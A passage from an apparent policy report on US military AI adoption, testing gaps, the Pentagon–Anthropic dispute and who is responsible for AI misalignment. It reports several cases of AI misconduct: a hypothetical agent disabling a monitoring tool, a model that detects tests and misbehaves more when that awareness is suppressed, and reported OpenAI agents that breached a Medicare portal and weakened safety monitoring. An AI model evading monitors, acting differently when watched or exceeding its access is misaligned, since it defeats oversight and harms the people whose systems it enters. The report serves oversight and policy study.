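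The department needs information from the seller to make that decision. Air Force officials told GAO that companies revealed too little about the data and algorithms behind their models. The "any lawful use" language doesn't prevent the department from asking for test results or access to training records, and a careful buyer would ask for both. But GAO found in another review that the department was one of four agencies that didn't require staff to collect lessons from buying AI, such as which contract terms on testing were useful. An office that negotiates a good testing clause therefore has no assured way to share it with other offices.

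### What the president's memorandum adds

Five months later, on June 5, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It also tells agencies to adopt AI faster, but it puts more emphasis on control. All AI that national security agencies adopt must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable".

The memorandum defines reliability and robustness to mean that a system performs as its operators require, including in unfamiliar conditions. Controllability means that people can monitor the system and correct it when necessary. Steerability means that people can shape its "internal behavior" so that it pursues the objectives they set, which is close to what AI researchers mean by alignment. Under these definitions, a system can be reliable without being steerable.

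This difference is less prominent in the rest of the text. Testing must assure confidentiality, integrity, reliability, availability and interoperability, but the requirement leaves out steerability and controllability. The definition of AI incident response covers loss of data and degraded performance, including from malfunctions and attacks. Suppose an AI agent switched off a monitoring tool to finish its work on time. Officials could argue that there had been no incident, because no data was lost and the agent's performance did not suffer.

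It would be wrong, though, to say that the memorandum makes nobody responsible for assurance. Most of the relevant tasks have named officials and a deadline:

| Task | Who must do it | Due in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Update Directive 3000.09 | The secretary of war | September 3 |
| Policy for governing AI in national security systems | The Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget director | September 3 |
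| Plan for computing power, including an AI test range | The president's science adviser and the budget director | September 3 |
| Strategy for AI risk management and assurance, section 5(e) | The secretary of war and the directors of national intelligence and the National Security Agency (NSA) | October 3 |
| Standard test methods, section 5(f) | The secretary of war, through the NSA director, and the director of national intelligence | October 3 |
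| Research on making AI reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, section 5(d) | "Agencies" | No date |

The complaint is fair for section 5(d), on steerability research, which has no lead office, deadline or budget and depends on funding from Congress. This is a serious gap because steerability research is the part of the work most directly relevant to misalignment. Without it, the standard test methods can't include a reliable test for unwanted aims.

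The memorandum assigns responsibility for sections 5(e) and 5(f), but the choice of organizations suggests a focus on security. The NSA is well qualified to advise on protecting a model from theft and sabotage. The stated purpose of 5(e) is to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of important AI systems, which is the usual definition of information security. The memorandum doesn't mention CDAO or DOT&E. The NSA could extend its methods to misalignment, and the title of its task, "Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation", is broad enough to allow this, but the memorandum doesn't require it.

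The public can't easily tell how much of this work agencies have finished. White House officials review the results of both sections before publication, and agencies have to publish the test methods only "where appropriate". The memorandum also promised a classified annex. The NSA may have written a good test method even if the public never sees one.

Another clause requires agencies to make sure that no company can disable or significantly change an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This has a safety benefit, because a model that changes after testing is no longer the one that testers approved. But it also favors "always" over "never". If a company discovers a dangerous fault in a model, as OpenAI did with its agents in July 2026, it can switch off the version it uses itself but needs the government's approval to switch off the military's. The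 government then needs someone on hand who can understand the warning and has the authority to act on it.

The clause is also awkward to apply alongside Hegseth's 30-day rule. If the department takes a new version of each company's model every few weeks, it has to keep approving significant changes. An office with enough staff could test the model at each approval, but an understaffed one would probably start approving changes automatically.

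People with experience in the field saw the memorandum as more moderate than its language about past bureaucracy suggests. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's first central AI office, told Breaking Defense that he didn't see "a dramatic break" with earlier policy and that the memorandum emphasized the right things about testing and control. It replaces President Biden's memorandum on the same subject without repealing the Responsible AI principles. But it tells agencies to revise their policies to match, as Hegseth had in January, so some of the 29 unfinished lines of effort may be dropped.

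### Research on assurance

The Pentagon pays for research into making AI trustworthy. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds its riskier scientific work, has run several programs. GARD developed defenses against inputs that an enemy designs to fool an AI system, such as a pattern that makes a tank look like a truck. SABER set out to create a team that attacks battlefield AI to find its weaknesses. AI Quantified looks for mathematical ways to guarantee what an AI system can and can't do.

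These programs are evidence that the department does not ignore AI safety. It took up technical problems before any disaster forced it to, much as Sandia built Wilkes's switch before anyone had asked for a lock. But good research can go unused for a long time, as Sandia's tamper-resistant locks did. DARPA develops methods that the services and CDAO then have to adopt, and GAO found most of the problems in adoption. Marine Corps officials, for example, told GAO that they could not get the Responsible AI tools on classified systems.

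The research is also mostly about errors and enemy attacks. An unwanted aim in the model itself is a different problem from an outside attack, though some of the same skills help with both. A team that is good at attacking AI systems could also learn to design tests in which a model would gain from deceiving its operators.

The two orders of 2026 don't show whether the funding is adequate. Hegseth promised "substantial resources" for computing power but named no sum for testing, and Trump's research order has no budget. Neither order gives a figure to compare with the 6% of research computing that Anthropic estimated it was using for safety. A percentage for the Pentagon would also need careful reading, because the department mostly buys models that companies have already trained. It should therefore spend relatively little on computing and relatively more on people who can examine what it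 has bought.

### The case for moving quickly

The department's best argument is that people also die when testing delays the use of AI. According to Trump's memorandum, AI can protect American troops and make military operations more precise, so that fewer civilians die.

Suppose a new AI tool for spotting incoming drones would save ten lives a month, and thorough tests would delay it by three months. The delay would lead to 30 deaths. Suppose the tool also has a 2% chance of a hidden fault that would eventually kill 1,000 people, and that the tests would be certain to find it. Testing first would prevent an average of 20 deaths from the fault, fewer than the 30 from the delay, so the department should field the tool immediately. If the chance were 5%, testing would prevent an average of 50 deaths, and the department should wait.

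Whether waiting is worthwhile depends much more on the size of the disaster than on the length of the delay. In the example, waiting is worthwhile if the chance of a fault is above 3%. If the fault could kill a million people, that threshold would fall to about one in 33,000. Hegseth's preference for speed may well be right for most of the Pentagon's AI projects, which include office work and image analysis. It is much harder to defend for self-improving AI, where the possible harm is far larger and nobody can reliably estimate its probability.

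As an alternative to long tests, Hegseth wants to give AI to operators, gather their feedback within days and correct faults quickly. This can find some problems better than laboratory testing can. His strategy aims to give three million military and civilian staff access to leading models through a service called GenAI.mil. If each of them gave it one task a day, a fault that appeared once in a million tasks would occur about three times a day.

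But users can only report faults they recognize. They will notice a wrong map reference or a program that crashes. They are much less likely to notice that a model has left a weakness in some code, or that it behaves well only because it lacks the access to misbehave. The operators in GAO's cybersecurity tests missed attackers who were inside their systems for weeks. Field feedback is therefore better for improving reliability than for finding misalignment, which it does poorly. The department could collect field feedback on a model with limited access while specialists continue to test it.

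The pace is unlikely to slow soon. In September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's drone programs together under a four-star commander. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command's planners want it to begin operating by October 1, 2027. They also meant to tell the services by December 4 to create career fields for robotics. Rosen would expect the new career fields to work, because they would give officers who specialize in autonomous weapons a path to promotion. Testers of those weapons would benefit too if the fields included them.

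### What Congress has done

Congress ordered both of GAO's reviews, which is why so much of this is public. GAO can only recommend changes. Its older recommendations on the AI workforce and on cooperation between offices were still open in May 2026, and it has suggested that Congress consider directing the department to carry them out.

Some senators have criticized or questioned the Pentagon's approach. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called the cuts at DOT&E reckless. After Trump signed his memorandum, Elizabeth Warren demanded hearings on whether the rush to adopt AI was leaving Americans exposed, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*. A week after the signing, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth to ask how the department would reduce the risks if the revised Directive 3000.09 sped up fielding, shortened testing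 or limited commanders' judgment over the use of force.

Senator Gallego's office asked the Pentagon to answer six questions by June 26, including how it would prevent AI-enabled weapons from attacking American troops and whether it had considered that an enemy might deliberately cause an accident to turn a host country against American bases. Both questions concern dangers to the military's own people or its access abroad. Judging by history, the Pentagon will probably take these dangers more seriously than harm that affects others or comes later.

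Legislators have also tried to learn when the department makes exceptions. ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, describes a provision that would require the defense secretary to tell the congressional defense committees about any waiver of Directive 3000.09 within 30 days. The notice would have to include a description of the weapon, the reason for the waiver and its duration. This would make evasion easier to detect, which matters a great deal in Feaver's theory. But the provision would cover only that directive, which is about weapons. If the Barrier Removal Board waived a test for an AI model that isn't a weapon, the provision wouldn't require anyone to report it.

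Congress's strongest tools are funding and legislation, and the Pentagon may not always wait for either. The new command's planners want some powers that require legislation. According to Vincent, they wrote that if Congress doesn't act, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary."

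## Do security organizations treat loss of control over AI as their problem?

American security practitioners worry about losing control of AI, but no Pentagon office appears to be responsible for finding misalignment in self-improving systems. Congress has given a task close to this one to a committee of senior officials, but the committee has no staff or money of its own. A civilian institute in Britain has the clearest responsibility for misalignment of any government body.

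### Why misalignment needs its own specialists

*Off Target* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), argues that misalignment is not already part of the work of offices that test software for errors or keep hackers out, though those offices could claim it is. CNAS is a Washington research organization that works mostly on defense. The paper points out that a more capable system is usually more reliable, but that greater capability can make misalignment worse. For example, an upgrade helps a targeting system that is merely inaccurate, but it makes one that has learned to look for the wrong targets better at finding them.

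Misalignment can also survive ordinary tests. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to reach a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of an obstacle course. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and still ran to the right-hand end. During training, seeking the coin and running to the right-hand end had led to the same place, so good training results could not reveal the mistake. Misalignment can arise without an adversary, although CNAS concedes that many of the same tools help against both misalignment and hacking.

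Tests become less informative when a model recognizes them. In some misalignment tests, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, indicated more than 80% of the time that it might be in a test, compared with less than 10% for its predecessor. The model misbehaved more when Anthropic suppressed the parts of it associated with this awareness.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of situations but never when it recognizes a test, which it does 80% of the time. Testers will see misbehavior in 1% of tests. If they run 100 tests, they have about a 37% chance of seeing none. If the model never recognized tests, that chance would be 0.6%.

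CNAS thinks misalignment may be more likely in national security work than elsewhere. War produces situations unlike those in a model's training. Developers also train models to be honest and harmless, while soldiers and spies sometimes have to deceive people and use force. A military model would have to learn to do these things only when authorized. The argument is plausible, but CNAS notes that researchers have barely studied whether military settings change how models behave.

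CNAS considers misalignment most dangerous in two areas, AI research and models' ability to copy themselves to outside computers. A model that helps build and evaluate its successor has the access of a trusted insider. CNAS therefore wants agencies to run exercises in which a team plays a misaligned model, with the same access the model would have, and tries to do harm undetected. It also suggests buying from at least two independent developers, so that agencies can use one company's model to check another's.

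CNAS also points out that the Pentagon's AI lexicon defines alignment as a measure of whether models "represent human preferences or values in their behaviors and outputs". This makes it somewhat more likely that Hegseth meant the technical sense of the word in his remark about the risks of "imperfect alignment".

### What practitioners fear

The best evidence on what security practitioners think comes from a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports answers from 111 people, collected between April 30 and July 15, 2026. Of the respondents, 87% had worked for the US government, for a median of ten years, and 47% of that group had served at the Pentagon. The survey had more than 70 questions, though some were optional or only for specialists.

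Respondents ranked AI's three greatest threats to US national security. Misuse by adversaries made the top three for 72% of them and automated disinformation for 51%. Security flaws in AI systems and people gradually ceding agency to AI tied at 39%. Ceding agency is the closest of these to loss of control, but it describes people handing over decisions and doesn't require a system with unwanted aims. Similarly, respondents' leading concern about military AI was that it would speed up operations beyond what commanders could manage.

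When asked directly about loss of control, the median respondent saw a 33% chance that AI would be operating outside human control within ten years, and 87% put the chance at 10% or more. But only 26% saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people by 2050. Many respondents must therefore expect loss of control to do limited harm, or have understood the phrase broadly enough to include fairly small incidents.

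IST's most striking result, stated in its foreword, is that a majority of respondents put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they find acceptable. This is weaker than it sounds, because only 56 people gave usable answers to both questions. The majority is 61% of them, or about 34 people, which is less than a third of the full sample. About nine of those 34 chose the same range for both answers and may not think the risk exceeds their limit.

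The sample probably also leans toward people who worry about AI. IST recruited through its own professional networks and acknowledges that this could bias the sample. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the survey, published a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. Recent headlines can't fully explain the high estimates, though, because the survey closed before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their security incidents of that summer.

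The survey offers less evidence about who should deal with the problem. According to IST's summary, respondents were clear that no institution had a way to act on a warning sign of lost control, but the detailed findings attribute this view to a "smaller but insistent group" who raised it in optional comments. Among the 42 people who answered the cybersecurity questions, none was highly confident that operators could regain control of an AI system that had exceeded its limits in cyberspace. Nearly half said it would depend entirely on how the system was built, which is a good reason to check systems before control is lost.

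### Who has the job at the Pentagon

The closest thing to an answer is the mandate of the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, which Congress ordered in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026. The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs lead the committee, and its members include the second-ranking officers of the armed services. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) makes the committee responsible for a policy on AI more advanced than any that now exists, including artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that matches people across most intellectual work. The committee must also propose guardrails and consider whether people could override such a system. The text mentions neither misalignment nor AI that builds its successors, although the term "risk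 mitigation" is broad enough to cover both.

The Pentagon had until April 1, 2026, to set up the committee. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) found no public sign by June 30 that it had done so or that the committee had met. Nothing public since then seems to settle the matter. The law doesn't require an announcement, so the lack of one doesn't prove neglect. The committee's report, due on January 31, 2027, will be a better test because the deputy secretary has to publish the unclassified part.

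Even a committee that started on time might meet only three or four times before reporting. Basumallik and colleagues worry that its busy members will send subordinates who can draft a report but can't settle disagreements. The committee also expires at the end of 2027, three months before OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher.

Interest from Congress could help, but legislators may steer the committee toward other subjects. Senator Jim Banks made sensible requests in March, but they all concerned an adversary. He asked Hegseth to have the committee identify China's most influential people in AI, examine Chinese security practices and investigate how someone might sabotage advanced models, according to Axios' *Senator pitches Chinese AI questions in Hegseth letter* (2026).

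Another provision of the same act gives a team led by CDAO until June 2027 to write a standard method for assessing AI models, and requires the department to assess its major systems by January 2028. But the definition of a major system excludes any with fewer than 500 users a year, and any that the department uses only for research, development, testing or evaluation. A model that helped train its successors inside a government laboratory could fall under both exclusions, in which case the department might still assess it, but the law wouldn't require it to.

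Responsibility for preventing theft and sabotage is clearer than responsibility for preventing loss of control. Lawfare notes that the act tells the NSA's AI Security Center to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from hostile states. By contrast, the research on steerable AI that Trump ordered in June has no lead office. A proposed amendment in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would have CDAO prepare the Pentagon for AGI. In November the Pentagon renamed CDAO the Super Intelligence Office but said its mission had not changed, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026).

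In October, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. Another of its four leaders is Emil Michael, the undersecretary who supervises CDAO. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the force has 120 days to analyze AI's risks and opportunities. It has no legal authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026).

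The task force might assign misalignment to an agency or leave it to companies. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may let industry leaders create their own organization to set safety and security standards.

### What the Pentagon and Anthropic meant by control

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was the most public argument of 2026 about who controls military AI. The department began using Claude in 2024 and signed a $200 million contract with Anthropic in July 2025. Anthropic's terms prohibited two uses, "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

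After Hegseth decided that contracts must allow any lawful use, he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24, 2026, and gave the company three days to agree. Anthropic refused on February 26. Over the following week, Trump and Hegseth ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain.

For Anthropic, control meant limits on what anyone, including the government, could do with the model. Amodei argued that current models weren't reliable enough for weapons that act without human involvement, and that AI made mass surveillance possible on a scale the law hadn't anticipated. The company also told the courts that the government was punishing it for refusing.

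The Pentagon took control to mean that commanders and elected leaders decide how to use a lawful tool. The department has said it doesn't intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. It objected instead to a company having a say in the matter. Trump accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the government by dictating military policy.

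Both sides had a point. Anthropic is not elected, and a military that depends on a supplier's permission could lose a capability in the middle of a war. But a developer may know better than its customer what a model can't do safely, and the Pentagon was taking on more responsibility for judging that after halving the staff that oversees its weapons tests.

In March, Michael said that Claude would "pollute" the supply chain because Anthropic had built its own policy preferences into the model. From an operator's point of view, a model that follows its developer's values against lawful orders is misaligned. The Pentagon therefore recognized one form of misalignment, but it blamed the supplier. Replacing the supplier removes that company's preferences, but the new model might still have aims that neither its developer nor the Pentagon intended.

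The litigation has produced a split result because the government relied on two laws. Anthropic (2026) explained in its brief to the federal appeals court in Washington that it had to challenge the two designations in different courts. A judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California blocked one of them in March and found it unlawful in August. The court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the government's supporting record "slim".

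The appeals court in Washington was more deferential. In April it refused to suspend the other designation, reasoning that a company's financial loss mattered less than keeping judges from managing how the military gets AI during a conflict, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 it upheld the designation by two votes to one, with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had enough grounds to see a national security risk in keeping Claude in its systems, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

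The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that the court's majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a risk. The Next Web reported in October that Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November. The judges were deciding how much power Hegseth has over suppliers, so they had no reason to ask whether either side could control a misaligned model.

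### Control in British and Chinese military policy

Britain's Ministry of Defence published rules on "dependable" AI in November 2024. They require the main parts of the ministry to name a senior officer responsible for AI. The rules apply to AI in general and deal mostly with safety, reliability and legal responsibility. They don't appear to treat misalignment in self-improving systems as a separate problem.

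Chinese officials often call for AI that is safe, reliable and controllable. In a 2021 position paper on military AI, China urged governments to keep weapons under human control. A 2025 commentary in the PLA Daily, the Chinese military's newspaper, argued that AI should assist commanders and not replace them. In November 2024, Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Among IST's American respondents, 96% support the same position.

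These statements are mostly about having humans make the decisions. They are weak evidence of what the Chinese military does in practice, because it publishes little about its testing. CNAS reports that the Chinese military has been looking to put language models into its command and intelligence systems, as the American services have.

### The civilian institutes

Two civilian bodies have a security mandate and more direct experience of testing advanced models. The American one is the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which until recently was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It assesses the safety of new AI models with companies' voluntary cooperation. In March, CNAS urged it to add alignment to its focus areas, which suggests that alignment wasn't already one.

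The center is poorly equipped to take on more work. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that it receives $10 million a year, about one eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has stopped publishing its research. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Both terms were much shorter than a two-year military posting. The head of the center's parent agency has been acting director since.

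Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that political pressure will soften the center's findings, while others think closer ties to the White House could bring it money and influence. Some of the center's work may also be moving out of public view. Under a June executive order, agencies including the NSA and the center's parent agency must create a classified process for benchmarking advanced AI, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). A bill to establish the center in law could make its position more secure. The House science committee approved the bill that month, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

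Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the country's science and technology department. By the same comparison, its budget is around $80 million a year. It tests advanced models for misaligned behavior and pays outside researchers to work on the problem. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million research fund backed by companies, charities and foreign government bodies. The fund is small compared with any major weapons program, but none of the American bodies is known to have a budget specifically for alignment.

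| Body | Military or civilian | Assignment closest to loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Steering Committee | Military | Policy for AI more advanced than today's |
| CDAO, now the Super Intelligence Office | Military | Standard assessments of AI models |
| NSA's AI Security Center | Military | Protection from theft and sabotage |
| British Ministry of Defence | Military | Rules on dependable AI |
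| Super Intelligence Force | Civilian, under the intelligence director | Report on AI's risks and opportunities |
| US center at the Commerce Department | Civilian | Safety tests of new models |
| British AI Security Institute | Civilian | Safety tests and alignment research |

The military bodies have authority over military AI, but none has been publicly assigned to look for misalignment. The British institute has been assigned to look for it but can't order the Ministry of Defence to withdraw a system. Naval Reactors has both the expertise and the power to stop work. A defense ministry could partly combine the two by giving the institute's testers security clearances and agreeing in advance to delay any system that failed their tests.

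## Would private AI laboratories do better?

If a national security organization did not build self-improving AI, a company probably would. The leading AI companies have more AI experts than the Pentagon, leaders who can stay longer, and records that outsiders can partly inspect. But they also race each other, would bear only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe, and have withdrawn promises to pause even if their competitors did not.

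| | Leading AI companies | American defense organizations |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Founders can stay for decades, but rivals may be only months behind | Most postings last two or three years |
| Share of the harm | Lawsuits and lost business, up to the company's whole value | Harm to their own forces, but little of the harm abroad |
| Competitive pressure | Other companies and investors | Adversaries, and orders to move faster |
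| Outside checks | Mostly voluntary, and companies can redact the results | Congress can order them, but much stays secret |
| Access to experts | They employ many of the leading ones | Short of AI specialists and testers |
| Power to stop | Executives have it, but safety staff may not | No office is known to have it for misalignment |

### What companies spend and how outsiders grade them

Anthropic estimated that safety took about 6% of its research computing in one week of July, one of the few public figures on spending. EconoTimes reports that AI-driven research took about 12% that week. The two categories may overlap, since AI agents can do safety research.

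For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven independent experts graded nine companies on evidence up to June 3. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta got a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. On existential safety, which includes a company's strategy for controlling very advanced AI, no company scored above a D+ and six failed.

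These grades partly reward openness, and four of the companies didn't answer the institute's questionnaire. The institute also campaigns against developing superintelligence for now, although it left the grading to an outside panel. Even so, the grades show that "a private laboratory" is a vague benchmark. A defense program that only matched xAI, where the panel saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team, would do much less for safety than one that matched Anthropic. Nobody has graded the Pentagon on this scale, but it would probably do badly on existential safety because it has no office publicly responsible for misalignment.

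### Founders, liability and customers

Company founders don't rotate to a new post every two years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from Anthropic's stock market filing that a special share will let the founders largely run the company indefinitely. In the earlier example of a 2% yearly hazard, a founder who expected to stay 20 years would count the full 33 units of expected loss.

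But a founder may count only the company's share of the loss. Over 20 years, the fix that costs 10 units is worth buying only if the company bears at least 30% of the harm. It might bear that much if its chatbot harmed a customer who sued. In a catastrophe, though, shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth. If a company worth $1 trillion caused $10 trillion in damage, it would bear at most 10% of the harm, and even a founder who stayed forever would have no selfish reason to buy the fix.

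Anthropic, at least, has enough money to invest in safety. By Mowshowitz's count, it has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. It has also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power, which pressures it to keep growing.

Customers can give a company a reason to invest in safety. CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026) divides the market into businesses, consumers, governments and companies' own internal use. It expects businesses and governments to be more cautious buyers than consumers, who know less about a product's risks and don't bear all of the harm. A model that helps train its successor is used internally, so there is no outside customer to demand safety. CNAS therefore wants companies to tell the government about severe risks from their internal systems, and wants clearer liability law and insurance to make companies pay for more of the harm they cause.

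Its view of government buyers looks optimistic, given Hegseth's emphasis on speed and the weapons contracts that left out cybersecurity. Business customers are likely to punish leaks and visible errors, but they cannot easily detect a hidden aim in an AI system.

### Promises to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the unilateral commitments in its safety policy, including one to pause if its models became too dangerous. The argument for doing so, according to *AI Safety Newsletter #69* from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, is that a company that paused alone would fall behind while doing little to reduce the overall risk. The center argues that looser commitments speed up development, which gives companies a reason to loosen them further. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, said Anthropic was dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself.

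OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned such pledges, according to the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of a slowdown or pause, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support one. But they would act only if well-funded companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. None offered to go first or defined what would trigger a pause.

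Making such an offer conditional is reasonable in a race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, rivals can restrain each other if they think the danger is high and can see what the other side is doing. Some people at these companies do think it is high. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was more than 10%, and that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Another Fortune (2026) article reported that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, saying that it and OpenAI cared more about beating rivals than about safety. Awareness of the danger has evidently not been enough to stop the race.

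*The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while it "races to build it first". A coalition published the statement on November 18, the day before the company's shares were due to start trading. The signers include Nobel laureates, safety researchers and people who want AI built as fast as possible. The Center for AI Safety announced the campaign in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). According to Constantin's *‘Not a safe AI company’* (2026), the center also accused Anthropic of presenting self-improvement to investors as an advantage and of lobbying to weaken safety bills.

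Some of this is well supported. Anthropic dropped the pause commitments, and by Mowshowitz's reading it told investors it would lose to rivals if it failed to automate its own research. But whether Anthropic is "not a safe AI company" depends on the benchmark. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, signed the statement four months after the institute's panel ranked Anthropic first of nine companies. Both judgments can be right, since the best of the nine may still invest far less in safety than the social benchmark requires. Some of the signers work for other AI companies.

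Anthropic had answered similar criticism in September, after Coxon resigned. In City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, a spokesperson said that the company has "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and has always been open about the risks. The company also pointed to its policy on when to slow development, which it had weakened in February.

Companies can still stop work when their executives want to, as OpenAI did for two weeks in July. It is less clear that anyone else at the company can make them stop. The Future of Life Institute urged OpenAI to stop letting its leaders overrule its Safety Advisory Group, and could not tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without executives' consent. By contrast, a Navy program manager can't waive a SUBSAFE requirement alone. The government can also intervene, as it did in June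 when the Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release. It is hard to think of an outside body that could stop a classified government project that quickly.

### Checks by outsiders

Companies largely set the terms on which outsiders inspect them. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment for its eleven weeks at Anthropic and described its access to internal data as "unprecedented". Anthropic could remove any nonpublic information from METR's report, and said its redactions were meant to avoid helping other developers move faster. But METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted information. Anthropic had more control over an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and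 Barnes, 2026). It could have vetoed that review entirely, though it removed nothing.

METR found problems even on these terms. In the *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR staff objected that Anthropic's February report overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. In November, METR found that the August report had understated the acceleration. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's private central estimate was just below a factor of two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. The wording "not yet by a factor of 2" was therefore defensible, but METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

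By early November Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company had already met it. Cotra works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report. On November 10 Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

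Companies also disclose some failures themselves. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic revealed in August that a safeguard against helping people make biological weapons had been missing from 133 million contractor chats over eleven months. The company also raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

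Fortune reported in October that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. In one case, an agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). Later in October, OpenAI described two more cases in which agents had weakened its safety monitoring. The company said the behavior could be "benign" over-persistence but it had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News.

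Three months is a long time to leave a government unaware that an agent has broken into its system. Disclosure still came much sooner than in the Minuteman case, where Blair's account of the zeros appeared more than 25 years after SAC had changed its procedures. But this comparison may make the companies look more open than they are, because outsiders don't know what they haven't disclosed.

Congress can order an inspection of the Pentagon, as it did for both of GAO's recent reviews. This is an advantage over private companies, which can usually withdraw their cooperation, as Anthropic did when it ended METR's check on how it divided its computing power. Anthropic now plans to embed evaluators from several organizations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes an earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google,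 Meta and OpenAI that assessed the risk from misaligned agents inside the companies. Mowshowitz has suggested that Congress use a subpoena to compel Anthropic to show it the full evidence.

### Would a central state project be safer?

Supporters of a central project argue that it could slow down without losing to a domestic competitor, share safety findings among all its researchers, and guard its models better. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and companies. Belfield expects the partnership to be safer and less prone to misuse than projects run by big companies or a single state.

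The case is most convincing on security. RAND has defined five levels of protection for AI models. In 2024 Belfield wrote that no company had reached the third, so none could be expected to stop organized cybercriminals or dishonest insiders. Companies may need help from intelligence agencies to keep out a hostile state.

A central project would also reduce the number of competitors, but it might make the remaining ones more hostile. In the simplest case of *Racing to the Precipice*, safety falls as the product of the number of teams and their enmity rises. If capability ranges from 0 to 1, five companies with an enmity of 0.4 choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If governments merge them into two national projects and enmity rises to 0.6, the chance falls to 17%. If enmity rises to 1, the chance is 50%, the same as before the merger.

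Leicht argues in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* that greater government involvement could make racing worse by turning a commercial contest into a military one. Officials could also dismiss outside experts for not knowing what the secret systems can do, and could use national security to keep decisions about risk away from the public. Leicht considers the change irreversible. That may be too strong, because Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954, about a decade after the government built the bomb, although nuclear weapons stayed under government control.

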